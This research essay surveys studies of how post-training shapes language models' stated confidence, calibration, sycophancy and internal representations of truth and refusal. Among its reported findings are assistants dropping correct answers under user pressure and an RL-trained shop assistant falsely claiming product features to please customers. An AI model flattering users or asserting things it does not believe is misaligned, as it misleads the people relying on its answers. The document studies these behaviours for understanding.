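A reward model shouldn't prefer a high confidence rating on a bad reply, though a good reply may deserve one. This preference is similar to a bonus for high reports, which makes a proper scoring rule improper, but nobody intended it. Preference data rarely include numerical ratings, so the trained models probably learned to sound confident from ordinary wording and generalized this to numbers. Leng and colleagues didn't test whether the models' credences had also risen.

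Overconfidence can also appear in training without raters. In an experiment from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's accuracy improved, but its confidence increased throughout training, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that fine-tuning on example answers encourages calibration because it uses the same penalty as pre-training. They say reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization instead favour whichever answer is better, even if only slightly, so probability becomes concentrated on that answer.

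Their experiment supports only part of this. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks, using a different method for each copy. For some tasks they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its answer, and for others as the probability that it would say "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

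| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization made the model's confidence less reliable. But reinforcement learning worsened neither the calibration error nor the ranking, and direct preference optimization worsened only the ranking. They attribute the lower calibration errors to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and results. The original Qwen model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what that training did to it the first time. There is much better evidence that example answers repair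 the model's confidence than there is about what damages it.

Part of the problem may come from the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. It might be reasonable for a model to be more confident in its own answers than in a stranger's, but if this makes it worse at judging when it is wrong, its confidence depends partly on who seems to be speaking rather than on a settled estimate of whether the answer is correct.

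Overconfidence in its own answers may distort a model's risk estimates in the opposite direction from pessimism. If a model answers that a woman with a sore calf has no clot, overconfidence means it gives a clot too low a probability, perhaps 3% where the evidence supports 10%. Most individual harms are unlikely, so overconfidence, the best-documented effect of post-training on confidence, would often make a model understate them. Safety training could still push its estimates of harm upward, and the two distortions might partly cancel.

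### What easy repair can show

Researchers have found several fairly cheap ways to reduce overconfidence. Leng and colleagues gave their reward model some extra training, so that it preferred high ratings on better replies and low ratings on worse ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

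r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reply's score without the rating, a is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence therefore pays when a reply is better than average and costs when it is worse. This isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is a straight line in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1. It reduced calibration error all the same, perhaps because training stopped well short of the optimum.

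*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a larger improvement from training on calibration, which cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper concludes that the pre-trained model already contained the information it needed and that training made it better at putting that information into words. Other methods change the network's activity directly. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that altering ten internal components greatly improved calibration, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an internal estimate of accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match.

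If a little training can restore calibration, the model probably already had the information about which answers are right. This inference is reasonable, but some repairs support it better than others. Repair by training usually relies on labels that mark answers as right or wrong, so it can teach a model which kinds of question it tends to fail. Xie and colleagues tested their repaired model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on, and its ranking score rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling the model's confidence could have reduced the calibration error, but it couldn't have improved the ranking, since it leaves answers in the same order. Training must have brought out information that the model wasn't using, or added some. Altering ten components is better evidence because it leaves less room for new information. The original model's score of 0.806 is better evidence still, because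 it reflects the model before any repair.

It is harder to show that the information survived from pre-training, because that requires a measurement taken before post-training. *Wired for Overconfidence* studied only instruction-tuned models and left the comparison with pre-trained ones to future work.

The inference is weakest in the case that matters most for safety training, when a model's credence is distorted but still carries the information needed to correct it. A short period of training on the Brier score would teach the pessimistic model to divide its odds by nine. This would be just as easy if the model believed the right odds and only its reports were inflated. Easy repair is therefore evidence against a loss of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the earlier training changed the model's credence or only its reports.

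*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed within a narrow range even when reinforcement learning rewarded calibration. The models' average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although their success rate was 39.1% lower.

When repair works, it can make a confidence cut-off useful again. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up a trivia question whenever its confidence in its first answer was below a cut-off. Before the repair, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. A clinic that wanted a more cautious tool could have got one by raising the repaired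 model's cut-off, but raising the original model's would have made little difference.

### Facts, truth and refusal inside the network

A more direct way to look for changed beliefs is to compare the network's internal activity before and after post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, they compared the base version, which has only been through pre-training, with a version fine-tuned on example answers and a fully post-trained one. To find where the network handles a fact, they used a technique called causal tracing:

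1. Ask the model whether a true statement is true, such as that Paris is in France, and record its activations at every layer and every token.
2. Do the same for a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as that Seattle is in France.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one activation with the one recorded at the same place for the true statement.
4. Measure how far this moves the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", then repeat for every other place.

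If replacing the activations at one point in the model makes it treat Seattle as though it were in France, that point must carry information about where Seattle is. Averaging the effects over many pairs of statements gives a map of the important points. For Llama, the maps of the base and fully post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, which covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish translations and facts taken from post-training data.

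These correlations slightly exaggerate the similarity because Du and colleagues set every weak effect to zero before comparing the maps, and two maps with many zeros in the same places will correlate well. The effects at individual places sometimes differed by as much as half the scale. But the important places were clearly the same, mainly the subject, the object and the last token.

The representations in those places did change somewhat. Activations from the base version almost always worked when the researchers put them into a post-trained version, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones.

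Du and colleagues next looked for a representation of truth. The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. They averaged the points for true statements and the points for false ones, and called the direction from the false average to the true one the truthfulness direction. This direction was very similar before and after post-training. The base version's direction, used as a probe, classified statements in the fully post-trained Llama as true or false about as accurately as that model's own direction did. It was more accurate on three of six sets of statements and less accurate on the other three, never by more than four percentage points.

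A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. Adding the base version's truthfulness direction to the post-trained model's activations pushed its answers from "FALSE" to "TRUE", and subtracting it pushed them the other way. The base version's direction worked about as well as the post-trained model's own. The model therefore seems to use this representation when it answers, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

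The results for refusal were very different. The base Llama refused 21% of harmful requests, and the fully post-trained version refused 98%. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction for each version by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The base version's direction was not very similar to those of the post-trained versions, and it usually had little effect on whether the post-trained versions refused.

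So post-training changed how these models refuse much more than how they represent truth, roughly as the action-only hypothesis predicts. But a model's credence in a particular claim can change even if the truth direction is preserved, because credence depends on how far along that direction the claim lies.

Suppose a probe converts a position x on this line into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). A claim that a calf contains a clot might lie at −2.20, which gives 10%. If safety training moved it to −0.85, the probability would rise to 30%, even though the direction stayed the same. The test statements wouldn't reveal this shift either, because a plainly false statement that moved by the same amount, from −6 to −4.65, would rise only from 0.2% to 0.9%, and the probe would still correctly classify it as false.

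The statements in these experiments were simple and either true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. None concerned an uncertain future harm. To look for a pessimistic shift, researchers could apply one fixed probe to a model before and after safety training, using uncertain claims about harmful and neutral events, and check whether the harmful claims had moved further towards "true" than the neutral ones. They would need the neutral claims for comparison because fine-tuning might move all the activations a little.

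To find the source of the change in confidence, Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons, which make a model's output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the cause must lie elsewhere in the network.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A refusal direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests could combine the recognition that a request is harmful with the decision to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two separately, building on a method from Zhao and colleagues. The paper found a harmfulness direction by comparing closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measured it at the request itself, before the point where the model decides how to respond.

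In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the average harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which is a very clear separation. Yet this direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). A request can therefore move a long way towards "harmful" with little direct effect on the measure of refusal.

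Because a model can store its policy on harmful requests separately from its judgment of harm, rewarding refusals could change the policy without distorting the judgment. The measurements don't show whether training does leave the judgment alone, because they come from models that had already been through safety training. Recognising that a request is harmful is also different from estimating a risk. A question about making a bomb is plainly harmful even if there is only a tiny chance that anyone will build one, and a question about a sore calf is harmless even if a clot is likely.

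### Guessing rates

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess, but those differences may not reflect differences in confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that giving credit only for correct answers encourages models to attempt every question, so the test's main score also penalises wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined to answer.

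In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Astra's rate was high even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly.

Astra may be overconfident in its answers, or it may represent its uncertainty internally and answer anyway. Three hypothetical models have the same knowledge, and each faces 100 obscure questions on which its best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

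| Credence in best guess | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 70% | 50% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100% |

The model with a threshold of 20% gets the same score as the one with a credence of 70%, although the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly overconfident. The two calibrated models have exactly the same beliefs, but their rates are 0% and 100%. So we can't tell from the rate whether a credence or a threshold produced it. The same problem arose with the models trained on "incapable" reactions.

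Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026, using an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. If GPT-6 Astra had only raised its threshold for answering, it should have lost a few correct answers, because some guesses are lucky. So either it had enough extra knowledge to make up for that loss, or it had become better at identifying its wrong answers.

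Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer could help distinguish between the explanations, as it does for the cautious and pessimistic models. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its credence is above 50%. A model that follows this rule will stop guessing if its credence is 30% and keep answering if it is 70%. Asking each model how likely its answer is to be right would provide a second check, although training may have inflated the probability it states too.

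## Whether sycophancy changes beliefs or only answers

Suppose the woman with the sore calf adds that she thinks she has a blood clot, and the model raises its estimate above 10%. She knows how her leg feels, so her opinion is evidence, and the model would be wrong to ignore it. But the increase may still be sycophancy, which means giving a user's view more weight in an answer than it deserves as evidence.

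Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the rise. Suppose that 60% of people like her who have a clot think they have one, compared with 20% of those who don't, and that everyone else in both groups thinks they have strained a muscle. If she thinks she has a clot, the odds should triple from 1/9 to 1/3, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If she thinks she has strained a muscle, the odds should halve, which lowers the probability to about 5%.

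A sycophantic model might treat her opinion as stronger evidence than it is, or it might raise only the number it tells her.

| | Credence before she speaks | Factor applied to the odds | Credence afterwards | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable updating | 10% | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Overweighting her opinion | 10% | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Pleasing her without believing it | 10% | 3 | 25% | 50% |

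With both kinds of sycophancy, the model reports 50%. The two should lead to different behavior on matters where she has expressed no opinion. In the earlier bet on a scan, a model that gives her opinion too much weight should give up 0.30 points for a chance to win one point, while a model that changes only its answers to please her should decline. The main studies of sycophancy rely on less direct evidence than such a bet.

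### Preference training as a cause

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people reward it. That explanation draws heavily on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

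To find the cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features. They then used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

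A preference that small can still change behaviour a lot. If 56% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user, a reward model scores it about 0.24 higher. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11, so a model that endorsed a user's mistake 10% of the time would do so 55% of the time. But endorsing a mistake also loses the reward for truthfulness, which reduces this effect. This may be why some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell when Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the net difference in score a "reward tilt" and argues that it depends partly on how reliably the reward model recognises accurate corrections.

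Sharma and colleagues sometimes describe the assistants as modifying their beliefs, but their tests recorded only answers. They also acknowledge that how much a model should update on a user's view is "a nuanced question".

Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because models defer to claims before they have had any. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to the released assistants. They presented each multiple-choice question alone and with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They then measured two quantities. The gap is the log of the model's odds for its own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the claim reduces the gap. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

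Counting changed answers, as most earlier studies had done, mixes how far a claim moves a model with how strongly the model favored its own answer beforehand. If a base model gives its own answer 80% probability and the suggested one 10%, the gap in natural log probability is 2.1, and a shift of 2.5 toward the suggested answer changes its answer. If post-training makes those probabilities 98% and 1%, the gap is 4.6, and even a shift of 4 leaves the answer unchanged. The trained model would look less sycophantic although the claim had moved it more.

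Yao and colleagues measured the two separately and found that every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and responded more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. Post-training changed the size of these effects but not the order of the sources. A base model could learn that order without seeking approval, because when a professor gives an answer in a text, the rest of the text probably tends to treat it as correct.

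Giving in during a conversation seems to come from post-training instead. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that weighed the objection as evidence would need more of it to give up a firm belief. This is fairly good evidence that post-training taught models to change an answer on request, however confident they were in it.

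### The user's opinion and a stranger's

To separate sycophancy from sensible updating, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025, revised 2026) compared the effect of a user's opinion with that of the same opinion from someone else. Models were asked how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it would be acceptable in a particular country. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The neutral prompt gave evidence but no opinion, the third-party prompt added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the user prompt attributed that belief to the user instead ("I believe").

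The table shows the average changes in the log odds that the models reported when asked once for a probability.

| Model | Change for a third party's opinion | Further change for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

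All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight. For Llama 3.2 3B, the extra 0.62 would turn an estimate of 25% into 38%, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 the extra weight would turn it into 26%. The user knows no more than the third party in these tasks, so the extra weight is hard to justify as a response to evidence. The comparison would be less fair in the sore calf example, since only the user can feel the leg.

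Atwell and colleagues also compared each report with the model's own Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives when it is applied to the model's other estimates. They asked for the probability of the outcome without the evidence, P(X), and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did or did not occur. The posterior is then

P(E|X) × P(X) / [P(E|X) × P(X) + P(E|not X) × (1 − P(X))].

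With estimates of 10%, 60% and 20%, this is 25%, as in the example of the calf. A model that reported 40% would be off by 15 points. Nobody has to know the right answer to use this method, so it works for moral questions too.

The typical error was about 30 points even when the prompt contained no opinion, and adding the user's opinion changed it by no more than six points in any of the six models. The models' ordinary incoherence was therefore much larger than the effect of sycophancy on it. The user's opinion increased the error when the model's estimate was too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. This is mostly arithmetic, because the researchers looked at cases where the opinion had raised the estimate. The posterior is also calculated without the opinion, so a model that gave a well-informed user's view its proper weight would count as less rational.

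The researchers then retrained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. For BayesSFT, they chose the 600 estimates that best fitted the model's own Bayesian posteriors in the neutral condition, and fine-tuned the model to give the same estimates in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they used preference training on pairs of estimates to favour the one closer to the posterior. Both methods made the model's estimates significantly more consistent with Bayes' rule.

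BayesSFT also cut the extra weight on the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because the model learned to follow third parties too. The change for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the total effect of the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 with BayesDPO. Neither method rewards a model for recognising when a user knows something useful, because the target estimate is the same whether or not anyone has expressed an opinion.

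BASIL can't show whether the models came to believe what they reported. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability that a model states, and say it need not match any internal state. A model that overweights the user's opinion would get the same score as one that only adjusts its answers to please the user.

### Users, professors and private graders

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy has less to do with the user than its name suggests. They see it as one result of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answers as new information enters a conversation. This process is generally useful, but they argue that it goes wrong when the model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

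One study tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. For each question that a model had answered correctly, the study added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible. The sentence was attributed to the user, to a neutral third party such as a friend, or to a more credible source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

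The models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often, in many cases by a large margin. A user's report of a tool's output influenced most models nearly as much as output from a tool they had called themselves. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which agrees with BASIL.

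A model can reasonably follow a reliable source to a wrong answer. Suppose a question has ten options and, before a source suggests an answer, the model gives its own answer a 90% probability and the option the source will suggest 5%, making its own answer 18 times as likely. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it is 81 times as likely to suggest that option when the option is correct (90%) as when the model's answer is correct (about 1.1%). The suggestion therefore makes the source's option 4.5 times as likely as the model's answer, and the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the factor is 9 instead of 81, so the model's answer is still twice as likely and the model should keep it.

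Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models were trying to please the user by varying who would see the answer. In one condition, the user would see it and could respond, while in the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim influenced the models by a similar amount in both conditions.

The researchers checked whether the models had simply ignored the instructions about the audience. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a second decision in which one option earned points only if the user saw the response. In some versions, that option earned 0.8 points when the user saw the response, while the alternative always earned 0.4. The models could identify the audience and used that information when it affected their points.

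This is good evidence against calculated flattery, in which a model works out that agreement will win the user's approval. It is weaker evidence of a change in belief, because a habit of agreeing, learned from raters who rewarded it, would operate in private too. In both conditions, the model was also told that only factual correctness affected its score, so it had little reason to please the user even in the visible condition. The models returned only the letter of an option, which can't show whether they had become more confident in it. Shapira and colleagues say that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says.

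The model's response to source reliability is more informative, because a simple habit of agreeing with users doesn't explain why professors and textbooks influence it more than the user does. The model must somehow take account of how reliable the source is, as a system revising its beliefs would.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used another method to look for changes beyond verbal agreement. After each of several persuasive messages, they asked the model a separate yes-or-no question, read the probability of the first token of its answer, and left that question and answer out of the conversation. By their measure, GPT-4o mini resisted the basic persuasive messages on 84% of general-knowledge questions but only 43% of medical ones, and Llama 3.2 3B resisted on under 5% of the questions in each category. Asking models to state their confidence made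 them easier to sway. The results show that the change can extend beyond a polite reply to the persuader. But the persuasive messages were still in the model's context, so it could have given the answer they called for without believing it.

### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn?

Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus was also rejecting useful corrections. A test of sycophancy alone would not show this and would rank Opus far ahead.

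Opus may hold its answers more firmly, in which case any claim would move it less. Shapira and colleagues raise this possibility and address it by comparing each model with and without instructions not to be too agreeable. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to follow credible sources. This decline correlated closely with the decline in agreement with the user, at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for two open models, whose activations the researchers had also tried adjusting directly.

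They then looked for a shared mechanism inside the open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. Collect 512 conversations in which the model gave in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one.
2. Estimate, for each weight in the network, how much less likely those replies would become if the weight were zero.
3. Protect the weights that matter most for ordinary questions and instructions.
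4. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, out of several billion.
5. Test the pruned model on claims from credible sources, which played no part in choosing the weights.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, pruning lowered the rate of giving in from 57% to 38% for Llama and from 51% to 29% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The pruned models did about as well as before on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming, but they followed credible sources less often, including when those sources were right.

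The next table shows how much pruning reduced the effect of each kind of claim, measured by the change in the log odds of the answer.

| Claim | Llama, user | Llama, credible source | Qwen, user | Qwen, credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the correct answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| Endorses a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubts the model's wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
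| Doubts the model's correct answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

In each row, pruning affected deference to users and to credible sources about equally, which supports a shared mechanism. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, 39% of the weights chosen for Llama and 30% of those for Qwen were the same as before. Selecting weights for factual recall gave an overlap of about 1%. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave much higher overlaps, of 85% and 70%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

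The shared part could help the model repeat whichever option the prompt endorses, rather than revise its beliefs. Pruning it would then weaken the effect of endorsements much more than the effect of doubts, which suggest no new answer. Llama's results fit this explanation quite well, but Qwen's don't, because pruning weakened its response to doubts as much as its response to endorsements.

The sizes of the changes are another reason for caution. Before pruning, when a credible source endorsed a wrong answer, that answer's log odds in Qwen rose by about 25, which multiplies the odds by roughly 70 billion. A source that is right 90% of the time on questions with four or five options should multiply them by about 30. Token probabilities in a post-trained model can exaggerate its credences, so these figures show that the source's claims had an effect but don't measure how far any belief moved.

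Wishes are the hardest case for Shapira and colleagues' account, because a user's wish is no evidence about the right answer to a science question. When they tested statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option, Llama deferred to the wish 58% of the time, about as often as it did to users' beliefs and doubts. Qwen deferred to wishes 74% of the time. Pruning reduced these rates to 39% for Llama and 36% for Qwen, so the weights that support updating on claims also support doing what the user hopes for.

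An instruction to check the user's claims before agreeing reduced sycophancy much more when the user only wished for the wrong answer than when the user gave a reason for it. The rate at which Llama went along with the user fell from 58% to 4% for wishes and from 90% to 79% for reasons. For Qwen, it fell from 74% to 42% for wishes and from 72% to 70% for reasons. Since a short instruction can restore many of the original answers, the models probably hadn't come to believe what the user wished. But the instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy on a general test from 57% to 36%, so it may have disrupted more than sycophancy.

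### Claims that please the customer

Users' beliefs give a model some evidence to update on, even if it updates too much. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case without such evidence. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. An assistant in a simulated online shop had information about the features of three products, while the customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had that feature, lacked it, or had a listing that didn't say.

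One study compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The listing doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

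Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button, and the listing for the cheapest of the three ovens didn't mention one. Before training, the assistant said this wasn't specified. Afterwards, it said all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest. Such answers raised satisfaction ratings, which the training rewarded. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48% to more than 80%.

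To find out whether the model believed its claims, the researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability of the first token of its answer. After training, the model made these claims much more often, especially about features it considered unlikely. The researchers conclude that it had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

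They summarise this with the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability p that a model gives a statement and its explicit claim, scored 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. It is also near 0 for a systematic liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth. Training raised the index by 0.285.

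Suppose a model gives half the products a 90% probability of having the feature and the rest 10%. Before training, it claims the feature for 90% of the likely products and 10% of the unlikely ones, so the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. After training, it claims the feature for all the likely products and 80% of the unlikely ones. The correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although the model's beliefs have not changed.

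But the index could miss a change in belief. If training added five percentage points to every probability, the correlation would stay the same, so the index wouldn't show a general rise in optimism. A high index also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to the truth. A model that cared about the truth but required very little evidence before making a claim would also claim most features, and its claims would correlate weakly with its beliefs.

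The measure of belief has problems too. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", even when the listing didn't say whether the product had the feature. The model couldn't answer that it didn't know, and its probability might reflect a preference for one of the two answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The result is more convincing when the product lacked the feature, because the assistant could read that in the listing. False claims in that case still rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Training had probably changed what the assistant said far more than what it could tell from the listing.

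The distortion was optimistic, as expected from the reward, because customers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want. A reward for protective-sounding replies could instead produce false alarms, with the model calling a harmless calf dangerous even though its internal estimate of the danger remained accurate. Liang and colleagues didn't test such a reward, but their experiment shows how readily reinforcement learning can make a model's reports differ from the information it holds. The experiment is perhaps the clearest support for the report hypothesis, although it used small, old models and a simple task.

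### How both results can hold

The two studies put different pressures on a model. Shapira and colleagues asked models questions they had to answer from memory and added a claim about the answer. Such a claim could be evidence, and the models' responses depended on who made it. In the shop, the customer wanted the microwave to have a quick-start button, but nobody claimed that it had one. The assistant therefore had no evidence that the button existed, but training had rewarded it for pleasing the customer.

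In a single model, sycophancy could change beliefs in some cases and only answers in others. The model might give a professor's claim too much weight and actually become less sure of its own answer, then tell a customer something it has no reason to believe. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the two tendencies have different origins, since deference to claims comes from pre-training and giving in to objections comes mostly from post-training.

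Some evidence from inside the network also points to separate causes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. The replies were so alike that a classifier reading only the text identified the kind just 58% of the time, but a simple classifier could separate the model's activations perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Pruning also did not make Shapira and colleagues' models less likely overall to give overly positive feedback on users' work. Excessive praise and deference on factual questions therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

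The evidence that sycophancy changes beliefs is strongest when a model responds to a claim in proportion to how reliable the claim seems, and weakest when it responds to a wish, a bare objection or a reward for good news. Even in the strongest case, something in the conversation changes the belief. Training may affect how much weight the model gives to a user's opinion without affecting what it believes before the user states one.

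Sycophancy can therefore look like pessimism or hide it. A model that gives too much weight to users' opinions will overestimate the risk of a clot for a user who fears one and underestimate it for a user who is sure she has pulled a muscle. If most people who ask about sore calves are worried, its average estimate will be too high even if it has no general bias towards danger. To measure a pessimistic shift, researchers should ask for the probability when the user has expressed no opinion, then again after a worried remark and after a confident one. If safety training raises only the estimate after the worried remark, it has changed how the model responds to worried users, but the model's estimate of how often sore calves contain clots may be the same as before.

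## Motivated reasoning in trained models

Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by a preferred conclusion rather than by the evidence. If safety training makes a model favour cautious advice, the model might raise its estimate of the danger to justify that advice. The preference would then have changed what the model believes.

The idea of motivated reasoning comes from research on people. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal searches her memory for support and accepts the conclusion she wants only if she finds enough to persuade a neutral observer. A student who hopes to do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, without noticing that she would have recalled different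 memories if she had hoped for something else.

Kunda also discussed an old objection that motives may be unnecessary to explain such results. The student may expect to do well because her past experience makes success seem plausible. But some of the evidence on accuracy goals is hard to dismiss as a change only in what people say, because expecting to justify a judgment made people less biased only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence.

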